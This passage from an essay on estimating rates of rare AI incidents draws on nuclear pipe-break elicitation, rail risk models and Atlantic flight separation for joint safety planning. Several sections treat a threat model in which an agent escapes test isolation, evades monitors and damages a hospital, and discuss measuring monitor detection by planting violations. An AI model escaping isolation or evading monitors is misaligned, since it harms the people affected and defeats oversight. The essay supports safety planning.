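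Replayed conversations have a clear advantage over ordinary tests because models rarely recognise them as tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of each group of conventional tests. A public set of conversations could lose this advantage if developers train on it, even by accident. Whoever runs the test, the parties could replace part of the set every quarter and keep the new part secret.

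The parties would also have to keep the grader fixed. OpenAI has not done this even for its own models, and it warns readers not to directly compare Astra's scores with those in earlier system cards because policies, graders and datasets change. Whenever the parties update the grader, they should run the old and new versions on the same stored replies and publish both rates.

With these precautions, developers could probably now produce comparable rates for common chatbot failures, accurate to within a factor of two or three for most behaviours. To produce comparable rates for agents, they would need a public collection of realistic agent tasks, checked against private records as OpenAI checked WildChat.

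## Estimating rates by expert panel when no events have occurred

Estimating a pooled rate requires at least a few incidents, and a replay can only measure misbehaviour common enough to appear in a few hundred thousand replies. Some of the failures that worry planners most may never have happened. If no agent has disabled a power grid in T agent-hours, the record gives only the upper bound of 3/T, which could be far above the true rate.

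An expert panel adds specialists' knowledge of how such a failure would happen. The organisers break the failure into steps, train the panelists to express their uncertainty in numbers, and ask each for a median and a range. The panelists discuss and revise their answers, and the organisers combine the results. This can change an estimate greatly, as it did for large loss-of-coolant accidents at US nuclear plants.

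### The pipe-break panel

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a reactor leaks water faster than its normal supply can replace it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires emergency cooling systems to cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest coolant pipe, which is widely considered extremely unlikely. The NRC wanted to know whether a smaller break could serve as the standard, so it needed a frequency for each size of break. Its *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes how twelve experts estimated these frequencies.

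The first systematic estimate, in 1975, had fewer than 200 reactor-years of experience to draw on. According to the NRC, it relied mainly on data from oil and gas pipelines, adjusted for length. The expert panel's later estimates were generally much lower. Borrowing an AI incident rate from ordinary software would probably introduce similar errors.

The NRC collected the names of 55 qualified people, approached 25 and chose 12, each with at least 25 years of experience. They came from reactor vendors, a plant operator, consultancies, US laboratories and European regulatory bodies, and their specialties ranged from metal fatigue to plant operations. A trial run with the NRC's own staff had already exposed some mistakes. For example, the answers were worse when nobody interviewed the panelists, and many panelists found it too hard to forecast 35 years in one step.

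Before answering questions about pipes, the panelists and some of the organisers took a quiz on older American men and their illnesses. For each answer they gave a middle value, which they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Their ranges contained the true value in only 206 of 299 cases, or 69 percent. They did so more often for ratios, such as how common a disease is at 45 to 64 compared with 65 and over (71 percent), than for disease rates (61 percent). The difference is small and so was the group, but the result fits the study's premise that people judge ratios more easily than absolute rates.

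The main questions therefore asked for ratios. Four people first calculated how often certain well-defined pipes would break, using operating records or physical models of how cracks grow. Everyone then compared other pipes and components with these base cases. Suppose a base-case pipe breaks once in 100,000 years (the numbers are invented). A panelist who thinks another pipe is three times as likely to break, because its welds corrode faster, would answer 3, perhaps with a range of 0.5 to 20. This puts the second pipe's rate at 3 breaks in 100,000 years. Panelists also had to give reasons for their answers.

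The organisers interviewed each panelist separately for a day, so that group pressure couldn't affect the answers. The panelists refined them at home, met to discuss everyone's preliminary results, and could then revise their answers again. The organisers then calculated each panelist's total rate for each size of break, widened the ranges of those who seemed most overconfident, and took the geometric mean across the panel.

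These are the results for pressurised-water reactors, given as the average number of years between breaks at one reactor:

| Width of break, at least | 5th percentile of rate | Median rate | Mean rate | 95th percentile of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 inches | 1,400 | 260 | 140 | 43 |
| 3 inches | 4.8 million | 290,000 | 63,000 | 16,000 |
| 7 inches | 71 million | 3.2 million | 630,000 | 160,000 |
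| 31 inches | 29 billion | 830 million | 34 million | 12 million |

For the largest pipe, the range runs from once in 12 million years to once in 29 billion years. The panelists also disagreed with one another, and the confidence bounds that reflect this disagreement are up to a factor of 1,000 wide. They agreed much more about causes. Almost all thought welds were likely places for a failure, and most thought a small pipe would break completely more often than a large pipe would develop a hole of the same size. A panel on AI incidents might similarly be more useful for finding the weakest safeguard than for estimating a rate.

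### Checking and using the panel's figures

Only the smallest breaks had happened often enough to compare the panel's estimates with recorded rates. For boiling-water reactors, the recorded rate was 0.00055 a year and the panel's mean estimate was 0.00065. For pressurised-water reactors, the panel's mean was about twice the recorded rate, or five times if ruptured steam generator tubes are excluded. The NRC attributes the fivefold difference to the panelists' concern about a type of corrosion.

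This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many panelists had based their answers on the same operating record, and it doesn't show whether the panel was right about large breaks. The panelists also assumed that plants would follow the rules and operate much as they had before, while AI developers change their models and what they let agents do every few months.

Combining the panel's answers differently gave much higher means, so the NRC did not adopt one official set of numbers and told users to choose the results that suited their purpose. When its staff chose a smaller break size for the proposed rule, they started from the panel's more conservative results at a frequency of once in 100,000 years, according to the NRC's *Increased Enrichment of Conventional and Accident Tolerant Fuel Designs for Light-Water Reactors* (2025). They also considered operating experience and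 pipe geometry. Using the means in the table, that frequency would correspond to a break between 3 and 7 inches.

An AI panel would have to work much faster than this one did. The formal study began in February 2003. In December 2004, a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004), recommended revising the draft before asking the public to comment, and the final version appeared in April 2008. In February 2026, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) was still urging the NRC to remove the largest pipe break from the design requirements through a formal rule change.

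### How the combining rule changes the answer

Suppose five experts estimate how often a certain AI failure will happen. One says 1 in 100 a year, two say 1 in 1,000, one says 1 in 10,000 and one says 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic mean adds the five rates and divides by five. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root, which is the same as writing each rate as a power of ten and averaging the exponents. The exponents −2, −3, −3, −4 and −5 average −3.4, so the geometric mean is 10^(−3.4), or about 0.0004 a year.

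| Rule | All five experts | Without the highest | Without the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0024 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |

The first rule predicts a failure about every 400 years and the second about every 2,500. The experts' estimates are the same in both cases, so this sixfold difference comes entirely from the choice of rule.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, because it then gives the expected number of failures a year. However, the highest answer makes up 83 percent of the total, so the mean is close to that one expert's answer divided by five. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five answers are estimates of the same rate, each too high or too low by some factor. But a very low answer can lower it a lot, as the last column shows.

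The discussion round should help the parties choose. If the expert who said 1 in 100 knows of an attack route that the others have missed, averaging it away geometrically would be a mistake, and the others should probably raise their estimates. If that expert misread the question, the arithmetic mean would give the error far too much influence. The parties should still choose a default rule before anyone sees the answers. (Whether to plan on the mean or on an upper percentile is a separate decision.)

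### Weighting opinions

Both means weight all experts equally. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published a different approach in 1997 for estimating how strongly earthquakes might shake nuclear sites. The NRC lists this approach among the procedures it adapted for the pipe-break panel.

SSHAC's procedure is meant to represent the range of views that informed specialists would hold if they had all studied the same evidence. Supporters of competing models argue for them at workshops. Evaluators question the supporters, set aside their own preferences and give each model a weight, while separate reviewers check the process. Given the five estimates above, SSHAC's evaluators would ask whether a well-informed person could defend 1 in 100. If so, that figure would stay in the final distribution, even if most of the panel disliked it.

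The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests the experts. Along with the real questions, they answer perhaps ten others from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon find out. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, but experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

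Suppose four of the five experts each give ranges that miss the true answer on two of ten test questions, once too high and once too low, and the other true answers are evenly split around their medians. Their calibration scores would be about 0.83. The expert who said 1 in 100 misses four times, twice in each direction, and scores about 0.10. If all the ranges are equally narrow, weighting the experts by these scores lowers the arithmetic mean from 0.0024 to 0.0008.

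Cooke's method gives experts a reason to be honest about their uncertainty, but it depends on finding relevant test questions. The NRC's quiz about older men was good training but would have been a poor way to decide whose opinion on welds to trust. SSHAC's procedure avoids this problem by not scoring anyone, but that leaves it with no protection against an error shared by the whole field. Because AI experts may well share such an error, the parties should at least try to score them.

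### SaferAI's method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply elicitation to AI. They work with SaferAI, a French non-profit, and have mainly tested their method on criminals who use language models for cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
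3. Estimate these quantities without AI, using past cases where possible.
4. Choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that indicate how much a model could help.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a yearly risk.

In the fifth step, experts first give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, then their confidence that the truth lies within the range. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence. They make their estimates alone, then discuss and revise them, but do not have to agree. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity, and such people are rare.

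In each run, the simulation draws every quantity from the same expert, and it chooses each expert equally often. This can give a very different result from averaging the experts at each stage of an attack. Suppose an attack has three stages, and one expert gives each stage a 10 percent chance of success while another gives each 90 percent. The whole attack then has a 0.1 percent chance of success by the first expert's estimates and 73 percent by the second's, for an average of about 36 percent. Averaging the experts at each stage would instead give 50 percent per stage, or 12.5 percent overall. SaferAI's rule behaves like the arithmetic mean, so its results aren't directly comparable with the NRC's geometric means.

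Dividing an attack into more stages makes each stage easier to judge and shows where a safeguard would help most. But every extra stage describes the attack more narrowly, and real attackers can take routes that the stages don't cover. Murray and colleagues leave out a term for such routes to keep the model simple, which will tend to make their estimates too low.

To test their review process, they gave a cybersecurity expert a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons:

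| Stage | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attacker's code on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | A little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting confidential files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false values in the right direction. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works, at least for cybersecurity. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer and had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. They don't give his comments on the other nine values, so we can't tell how often he would have objected to a genuine estimate. His agreement with the team also doesn't show that the original numbers were accurate.

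Reviewers should look at individual stages because errors in them can partly cancel out in the final number. Here, the three original values multiply to 32 percent and the falsified ones to 19 percent, so someone who saw only the final number could easily have accepted the falsified one.

SaferAI has also tried replacing the panel with a language model that answers as five different cybersecurity specialists. Its answers closely matched the trends and reasoning of one of two human groups. When the model used two similar benchmarks to estimate the benefit to attackers, the results differed by less than 4 percentage points. That makes the method consistent, but five roles played by one model are likely to share its mistakes, so they shouldn't count as five independent experts.

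### Scenario writers and underwriters

Expert panels can only estimate the rates of failures they are asked about. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty with frontier AI, because nobody has yet thought of many of the possible catastrophes. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the cycle would repeat. Each round should identify some events that nobody had considered before, so that people can at least debate their probability.

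Keeping the groups independent seems wise, since writers who spend weeks on a disaster may come to overestimate its likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to limit excessive pessimism, because writers must turn a vague fear into a specific story that an underwriter can call implausible.

The precedent offered for asking underwriters is a 2024 exercise under the US government's terrorism insurance programme. The programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning. Insurers could answer by checking which buildings and workers they covered near that corner. But they were asked to assume that the bomb had gone off, so they did not have to estimate how likely such an attack was. The exercise therefore supports asking underwriters about cost much more than about the frequency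 estimates needed for a planning figure.

Detailed scenarios can also distort rate estimates. A bomb on that corner is much less likely than a bomb somewhere in an American city, although the detailed version may feel more real. If the underwriters estimate the rate of only the exact scenario, it will be far too low for planning. They need to estimate the rate of all the events the scenario represents, such as any agent disabling any large hospital, without counting overlapping scenarios twice.

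### Experts without a track record

Nobody has shown any skill at predicting unprecedented AI failures, and this is an objection to all these methods. Ziosi and colleagues find that the proper use and limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI have not been studied enough, and that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control.

Waiting to see whether rare failures occur is a slow way to check an expert's estimates. Suppose an expert estimates that each of ten unrelated failures has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year. If the expert is right, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them will occur in ten years. If the true rates are ten times higher, that chance is still 37 percent, so a decade without a failure would be only weak evidence that the expert was right.

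Some past forecasts of AI capabilities have been poor. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems a year later. The forecasters expected a score of about 13 percent, and the best system scored about 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong past records gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

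These forecasts were of test scores, not harm, and people who underestimate AI's mathematical ability could still overestimate the damage it will do. But a panel that expects capabilities to arrive later than they do will probably also overestimate how long it will be before agents can get past today's safeguards.

The best reply is that breaking a failure into steps leaves some that people can check. Take an agent that escapes from a test and seriously damages a hospital (the values are invented):

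| Step | Value | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs a year in which escaping would help the agent | 10,000 | Count them |
| The agent tries to escape | 1 in 100 | Repeat the tests |
| The attempt gets past the isolation | 1 in 50 | Hire people to attack it |
| Monitors fail to stop the agent in time | 1 in 10 | Plant violations |
| The escaped agent seriously damages a hospital | 1 in 1,000 | Expert judgement |

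Multiplying these gives 0.0002 a year, or once in 5,000 years. Only the last step depends wholly on judgement. If the experts' answers to it range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the result runs from once in 500 years to once in 50,000. The range is still very wide, but the parties know which step causes it and can see how much a better monitor would help.

Each failure rate also has to fit the situation it is applied to. An agent that can get past the isolation may be unusually good at evading monitors. If such agents always evaded the monitors, the measured failure rate of 1 in 10 would not apply, and the final rate would be ten times higher.

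The measurable steps could supply the test questions that Cooke's method needs. Before each new model is released, panelists could predict its escape rate in tests and its rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use, which developers can measure within weeks. An expert who is badly overconfident in these predictions should get less weight on the hospital question, though a good score wouldn't prove that anyone can answer it.

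Murray and colleagues hope to do something similar by registering predictions for future experiments on how much AI helps attackers. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks that also steal the victim's files, once language models can solve nearly all of the BountyBench benchmark. Security firms should be able to detect a rise that large, though its cause would be harder to establish because new models keep appearing while the attacks are being counted. If no rise came, the panel would have good reason to reconsider its estimates.

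## Agreeing on one figure and defending it

A group of developers that has pooled its records, replayed its customers' tasks and questioned a panel will have several estimates, each with a wide range. To plan together, the group needs one number for each kind of incident. Its members will still disagree, partly about facts and partly because they mean different things by "the estimate".

### Median, mean or upper percentile

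Suppose the parties agree completely about how uncertain a rate is. They think it is equally likely to be above or below 1 incident per million agent-hours and has a 5 percent chance of exceeding 10. If their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, these two numbers determine the whole distribution. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm is σ = ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40, and the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, or about 2.7 incidents per million agent-hours.

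| Figure | Rate per million agent-hours | Incidents in 10 million agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 10 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 100 |

A developer who expects 10 incidents and a regulator who expects 27 could therefore hold the same beliefs. The regulator's figure is the average number of incidents over all the possible rates, and the few very high rates raise it because they would bring so many incidents. The developer can still correctly point out that the true rate has a 76 percent chance of being below 27.

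The mean is the better default for most joint planning, because costs usually rise with the number of incidents and means can be added together. Five kinds of failure with the distribution above have an expected total of about 13 incidents per million agent-hours, but their medians add up to only 5. Their 95th percentiles add up to 50, which is far too cautious if the rates are independent, since the chance that all five are that high is about 1 in 3 million. An upper percentile makes more sense for a single decision where preparing too little is much worse than preparing too much, such as whether a response team could cope with a bad year.

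The mean's drawback is that it depends heavily on the upper end of the range, which nobody can check. If the 95th percentile were 30 times the median instead of 10, the mean would rise from 2.7 to 8.5 times the median. For the largest pipe break that the US nuclear regulator's panel considered, the mean was about 24 times the median. Anyone who argues for a wider range is also arguing for a higher planning figure, perhaps without realising it. The parties should agree to use the mean before they see any results, and publish the median and the 95th percentile beside it.

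### How Britain's railways build their figures

The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, maintains the Safety Risk Model of Britain's mainline railway for the many companies that run the trains and the track. Taig and Hunt (2012), in *Review of LU and RSSB Safety Risk Models*, trace the model to a 1996 requirement to review the risks of the whole network every three years. The first version came out in January 2001, during a national argument about which automatic train-stopping systems were worth their cost.

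The modellers work in four steps:

1. They list the hazards as "top events", such as a derailment or a fall on the stairs. Version 7, which was current in 2012, had 121 of them.
2. They estimate how often each event happens. For common events, they divide the recorded number by the amount of railway activity, consider whether the railway has changed, and multiply by today's activity. For events too rare for this, they use a fault tree, which works out the frequency from the combinations of causes that could lead to the event.
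3. They estimate the harm with an event tree, which branches according to what happens next. After a derailment, the branches include how far the train moves from the track, what it hits and how many people are on board.
4. They multiply frequency by average harm and add up the results, counting each injury as a fraction of a death.

Suppose that trains pass a red signal 200 times a year (the numbers are invented). Another train is in the way in 1 case in 100, and in 1 in 20 of those cases nothing stops the first train in time. The fault tree therefore gives 0.1 collisions a year. If a tenth of collisions kill 20 people and the rest kill nobody, the event tree gives an average of 2 deaths per collision. Collisions therefore add an average of 0.2 deaths a year to the total, even though most years have none.

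The real model has around 3,000 such causes and precursors. Most of the data comes from an industry database, where the companies enter and classify their own incidents and RSSB checks the entries. RSSB designed the database and the model to fit together, so a recorded incident usually has an obvious place in the model. London Underground often has to reanalyse its records before it can use them in its own separate model. AI developers could avoid that work by designing their incident forms and their estimate together.

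Where British records are insufficient, the modellers use engineering judgement and accidents abroad. For example, after a train hit a bus on a level crossing in Hungary, they added that kind of collision to their model and estimated how often it would happen in Britain.

Train operators, the track owner Network Rail and the safety regulator can all use the same results. RSSB's *Safety Risk Model* (2022) lists decisions the model has supported. One was how to respond when a train's radio fails, a question that could otherwise have led to strikes. Another was whether to refit power doors to make them less likely to trap and drag passengers. RSSB says the analysis averted up to £50 million of unnecessary spending. More recently, RSSB has used the model to compare the danger of running trains in extreme rain with the danger of the disruption from stopping them.

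### Challenges to the rail model

Taig and Hunt thought the model probably still overstated some risks modestly, because modellers tend to make cautious assumptions when they are very unsure about severe but rare events. Together, such assumptions can produce a large error because they multiply. Three assumptions that are each 40 percent too high make the result about 2.7 times what it should be, although none looks unreasonable alone.

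Comparing such a model with the record is hard because some of the deaths it predicts come from rare accidents that can kill many people at once. Version 7 predicted 10.4 passenger deaths a year, leaving out trespass and suicide, but Taig and Hunt counted only 34 in five years, or 6.8 a year. About 2.4 of the predicted 10.4 deaths came from train accidents, which killed no passengers in those five years. Without train accidents, the model predicted about 8 deaths a year, and five years at that rate would produce 34 or fewer about 19 percent of the time. Treating all 10.4 predicted deaths as separate events would put that chance at about 0.5 percent and could make the model look wrong. A good model of rare disasters should predict too many deaths for most five-year periods and far too few for some.

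London Underground's model did worse. Even without train accidents, it predicted 3.9 deaths a year when there had been four in five years. Taig and Hunt did not consider this a major reason to distrust the model, which seems too lenient, since chance alone would hardly ever produce so large a gap. They suspected the gap was partly due to old data. London Underground reviews only a few events each year, so some of its estimates date from when the railway was more dangerous. When it reviewed collisions and derailments in 2008, their estimated risk fell by about a factor of ten. The estimate for train fires had not been reviewed in the same way and now looked too large by comparison. An AI incident rate that combines estimates of different ages could develop this problem within months.

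The estimate also depends on which years are included. In 2010, London Underground estimated 1.88 deaths a year at platforms, although there had been none for more than three years, because it preferred to use a longer record. Two more years then passed without a death. At the estimated rate, the chance of five such years in a row is less than 0.01 percent. RSSB has less freedom to choose, because the government uses its model to track progress towards a safety target. It follows fairly formal rules about which data to include. Developers would benefit from similar rules, because without them each would have a reason to argue for the months that made its agents look safest.

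Taig and Hunt advised the regulator on whether it could base its priorities on the two models. They concluded that it could and should, because no other source gave a better picture of current risk. They also advised it to learn to use the models itself and make its own judgements. Their main criticism of the RSSB model was that it presented single numbers with no indication of how uncertain they were or where they came from. Readers could not tell which results were based on thousands of recorded falls and which on an engineer's judgement about a rare collision. RSSB was already planning to fix this.

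The reviewers' firm had used both models for a decade and had helped update parts of each, so they were not complete outsiders. This makes their praise a little less persuasive, but it probably also helped them find the weak points. They could also check the predictions against recorded deaths, whereas an outsider checking predictions about AI agents would have little more than news reports to use.

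RSSB has continued to change the model. It began work on a new method by collecting and ranking users' needs, then checked the existing model against that list (Gilchrist and Harrison, 2021, *Developing a new Safety Risk Model (SRM) methodology*). By March 2022, the latest version included estimates of local risk.

### A dispute over the North Atlantic

The parties can also reach a figure by bargaining. Around 1950, the users of Washington National Airport agreed that aircraft under radar control should stay at least three miles apart. Controllers had wanted a smaller distance and pilots a larger one, according to a recollection in FAA/EUROCONTROL's *A Concept Paper for Separation Safety Modeling* (1998). The limits of radar screens played a part, but an unpublished study by US officials in the early 1970s stated that the radar minimums had no rationale. The rule may have been safe, but nobody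 can work out from a bargained figure how much the distance should change when radar improves.

Bargaining failed over how far apart jets should fly across the North Atlantic. In January 1966, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation standards, agreed to reduce the sideways distance between high-flying jets from 120 to 90 nautical miles so that more of them could use the best heights at busy times. *Pilots May Delay Atlantic Flights* (New Zealand Press Association, 1966) reports that two months later the international pilots' federation told its 27,000 members to refuse the new spacing. Pilots who could not get a 120-mile corridor would wait on the ground or fly lower, where jets burn more fuel, and might have to refuel in Newfoundland.

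ICAO had set up a planning group for the region in 1965. The group used land stations and ships to collect radar records of how far aircraft strayed from their routes. It adopted Reich's mathematical model of collisions and used accident statistics to choose a safety target. The existing 120-mile spacing met the target, but 90 miles did not, given how accurately aircraft could then navigate, so the pilots had been right by the group's own standard. Machol (1975) reports in *An Aircraft Collision Model* that a redesigned system eventually ended the dispute by giving the airlines at least the savings, and the pilots at least the safety, that they had first asked for.

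The group considered targets from 15 to 40 accidents per billion flight-hours before settling on 20. These numbers come from *Considerations on Collision Risk Analysis for Decision Making in the NAT Region* (1981), a paper that the US Federal Aviation Administration prepared for the planning group. The target has since become stricter, at 5 fatal accidents per billion flight-hours.

### From a target to something countable

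Checking such a target by waiting for collisions would take too long. One collision counts as two accidents, so a target of 20 accidents per billion flight-hours means 10 collisions. By the 3/T bound, showing that the rate was below this would take 300 million flight-hours without a collision, or more than 700 years at 1981 traffic levels. The model instead calculates the collision rate from events that happen often enough to count.

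Two aircraft on neighbouring routes collide only if they overlap sideways, vertically and lengthwise at the same moment. The group could estimate the traffic and most of the other quantities from flight data. For the sideways part, let f(y) be the probability density of an aircraft being y miles to one side of its route. The group described f as a mixture of two curves, a narrow one for normal flying and a wide one for blunders. Two aircraft on routes S miles apart overlap sideways when their errors differ by S, which has a density of

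C(S) = ∫ f(y) f(y − S) dy ≈ 2f(S)

The approximation works because one aircraft has nearly always strayed the whole distance while the other is close to its own route, and either could be the one that strayed.

When the group planned for a spacing of 60 miles, the target of 20 accidents per billion hours required C(60) to be at most 0.00000645 per mile, which limits f(60) to about 0.0000032. The density changes little between 50 and 70 miles from the route, a band 20 miles wide on each side, so aircraft could spend at most 40 × 0.0000032, or about 0.00013, of their flight time there. Radar could measure this proportion, which is 13 hours in every 100,000. To distinguish this rate from one twice as high, with a 5 percent chance of error either way, the group would need to observe 120,900 flights. If it checked the evidence after each flight and stopped when the answer was clear, it would need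 fewer than 70,000 on average, provided aircraft were meeting the limit.

The estimate of how often an escaped agent might damage a hospital relied on the same idea, since people could count or test most of its steps. But the link between those steps and the disaster is weaker than in aviation, because an agent might look for ways around its restrictions, unlike aircraft under separation rules.

### The American objection

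Monitoring from early 1978 did not show with enough confidence that aircraft were meeting the limit. Some members of the planning group thought the test was too strict. A crew that enters one waypoint (a position along the route) incorrectly endangers other aircraft mainly near that point, so these members proposed giving such errors less weight. The weighting usually lowered the estimated risk for the same flights. The planned 60-mile spacing took effect in October 1980, and the United States submitted its paper objecting to the weighting the following spring.

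FAA's main argument was that a target makes sense only with the model people used when they agreed on it. Suppose the old model overstates the risk threefold. A route system that just meets a target of 20 accidents per billion hours then has a true rate of about 7. If the parties switch to an accurate model and keep the target at 20, they will accept a system three times as dangerous as before without deciding to. They may have good reasons to accept more risk, but they should decide that openly.

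The weighting also averaged the risk along the route. Until then, the group had used the target as a limit at every point over the ocean. With averaging, a dangerous stretch could be acceptable if the risk on the rest of the route was low. The FAA added that the group had little data from the middle of the ocean, so it could not check whether errors there resembled those radar detected near the end of the crossing.

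The weighting may still have been right. Some errors are less dangerous than others, as the US paper acknowledged, and a model that ignores this will sometimes keep aircraft further apart than necessary. But the objection showed other members exactly which assumptions to examine, which a vote against the spacing would not have done. AI developers would face the same choice if they improved their estimate of the detection probability or replaced a cautious grader. They should run both versions on the same data and decide separately whether to change the target.

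Disagreement has remained a normal part of the system. ICAO's *NAT SPG Handbook* (2009) describes a planning group of nine countries, with airline and pilot organisations attending as observers and a separate working group of mathematicians. The people who lead its meetings must encourage consensus or identify clearly what is preventing it. If the planning group can't agree, its chairman can decide what it recommends.

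Spacing on the main Atlantic tracks fell to 30 miles in December 2015, according to the flight-operations group OPSGROUP. A trial of 23 miles followed, and IFALPA's *Implementation of the 23nm Lateral Separation Minimum Trial* (2016) set out the pilots' position. It pointed out that the emergency procedures for leaving a route assumed 60 miles between routes, and that about 150 flights a year had to divert.

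The authorities also publish checks against the target. NAARMO's *New York West Airspace Horizontal Safety Monitoring Report* (2018), from an FAA monitoring service, covers a neighbouring part of the Atlantic. In 2017, aircraft there flew about 251,575 hours and spent 164 minutes on routes they had no clearance for. Three cases of a control centre entering a route incorrectly accounted for 120 of those minutes. The estimated collision risk met the target of 5 per billion hours. Readers who doubt the result can see which few events it depends on.

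### An AI figure that people can argue with

The developers could make their own figure open to this kind of challenge by publishing the steps of the calculation, with a column for anyone who disagrees. These numbers are invented:

| Step | Agreed value | Developer C's value |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents per million agent-hours | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Share of incidents detected | 40% | 80% |
| Corrected rate | 3.0 | 1.5 |
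| Expected change with next quarter's models | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Planning figure | 4.5 | 2.25 |

C thinks the planning figure is twice as high as it should be. The table shows that the whole difference comes from the detection rate. Without it, the others might suspect C of wanting a lower number for commercial reasons, and C might suspect them of padding theirs. The participants could measure the detection rate by planting violations in their logs. Until then, they can use 4.5 and publish C's objection beside it.

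They should not settle on a number halfway between the two. A compromise of 3.4 would correspond to a detection rate of about 53 percent, which neither side believes. If a later test showed that monitors caught 40 percent of incidents, C could say that it had never accepted the method and ask to renegotiate. If the parties had agreed on the steps, they would only have to put the measured value in the second row.

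Each row also needs a range and a source, so that the figure avoids the fault Taig and Hunt found in the rail model. A detection rate measured on 200 planted violations deserves more trust than one estimated in a discussion among engineers, even if both are 40 percent. Any deliberate caution should have its own row, so that critics can find it and the parties can remove it without redoing the rest.

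### One error for everyone

The most serious objection to a shared figure is that an error in it affects everyone who uses it at once. Suppose five developers make separate estimates, and each has a 20 percent chance of badly underestimating the incident rate and so being unprepared. On average, one of the five will be unprepared. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are unprepared is about 1 in 3,000. Suppose instead that they pool their data and make one better estimate, with a 10 percent chance of the same error. The average number of unprepared developers falls to 0.5, but the chance that all five are unprepared rises to 1 in 10.

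Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse it is for all the developers to fail at once. If each developer deals with its own incidents, the shared estimate is better because it halves the expected number of failures. If developers rely on one another in a crisis, for example by lending engineers or taking over each other's customers, separate estimates could be safer.

However, separate estimates are unlikely to have independent errors, because developers read the same research and may make similar assumptions about how well their monitors work. If all five wrongly believe that monitors catch most escapes, their private figures will all be too low, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Publishing a shared figure with its assumptions would at least give outsiders a chance to notice the mistake.

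Supporters of a shared figure can also reply that members remain free to make and publish their own estimates. The railways show that this freedom can make little difference in practice. RSSB gave train operators templates for building local versions of its model, but Taig and Hunt found that use of them varied. They thought most operators would not go far wrong by relying on the national results. That may be true, but it also gives a busy company little reason to build its own version. Operators that did use the templates adopted RSSB's structure, so they would probably have repeated any mistake in it. The North Atlantic case supports the reply better, because the US government and the pilots' federation had their own experts and were willing to disagree in public.

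AI developers' private estimates would be a useful check only if they wrote them down before seeing the shared figure, since people tend to drift towards a number they have already heard. At least some developers would also have to use different methods, such as replaying real tasks instead of counting incidents. Developers may be reluctant to publish their estimates under their own names, because a high estimate could help a plaintiff in court and a low one could look like advertising. The group could instead publish the range without names, for instance a planning figure of 4.5 with private estimates from 2 to 14. A regulator would then know that at least one developer expects about three times as many incidents as the plan allows for, and could ask the group what that developer might have seen.

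## Using the figure in joint safety planning

An agreed incident rate is useful only if a higher or lower figure would change someone's decision. The closer the rate is to the point where the decision would change, the more accurate it needs to be, so a rate that is accurate enough for choosing whom to inspect may not be accurate enough for pricing insurance.

Take the pooled rate of 0.8 incidents per million agent-hours for developers D to G, with its 95 percent interval of 0.35 to 1.58. Suppose that the four now expect to run 50 million agent-hours a month between them and have set up a joint response team. They should plan for 40 incidents a month, though the interval allows anything from 17 to 79. (The other quantities in this plan are invented too.)

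### People and monitors

If each incident takes six working days to investigate and an investigator works 20 days a month, the team needs 12 investigators. It would need 5 at the low end of the interval and 24 at the high end. Random variation from month to month matters less than this uncertainty about the rate. If the true rate is exactly 0.8, about one month in 20 will still bring more than 50 incidents, which is enough work for 15 investigators.

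The developers can tolerate an error of a factor of two here because they will discover it quickly. One month with 40 incidents narrows the range to between 29 and 54 a month, and contractors can cover any staff shortage in the meantime. The developers can also use the recorded rate without correcting it for undetected incidents, since they only investigate the incidents they detect.

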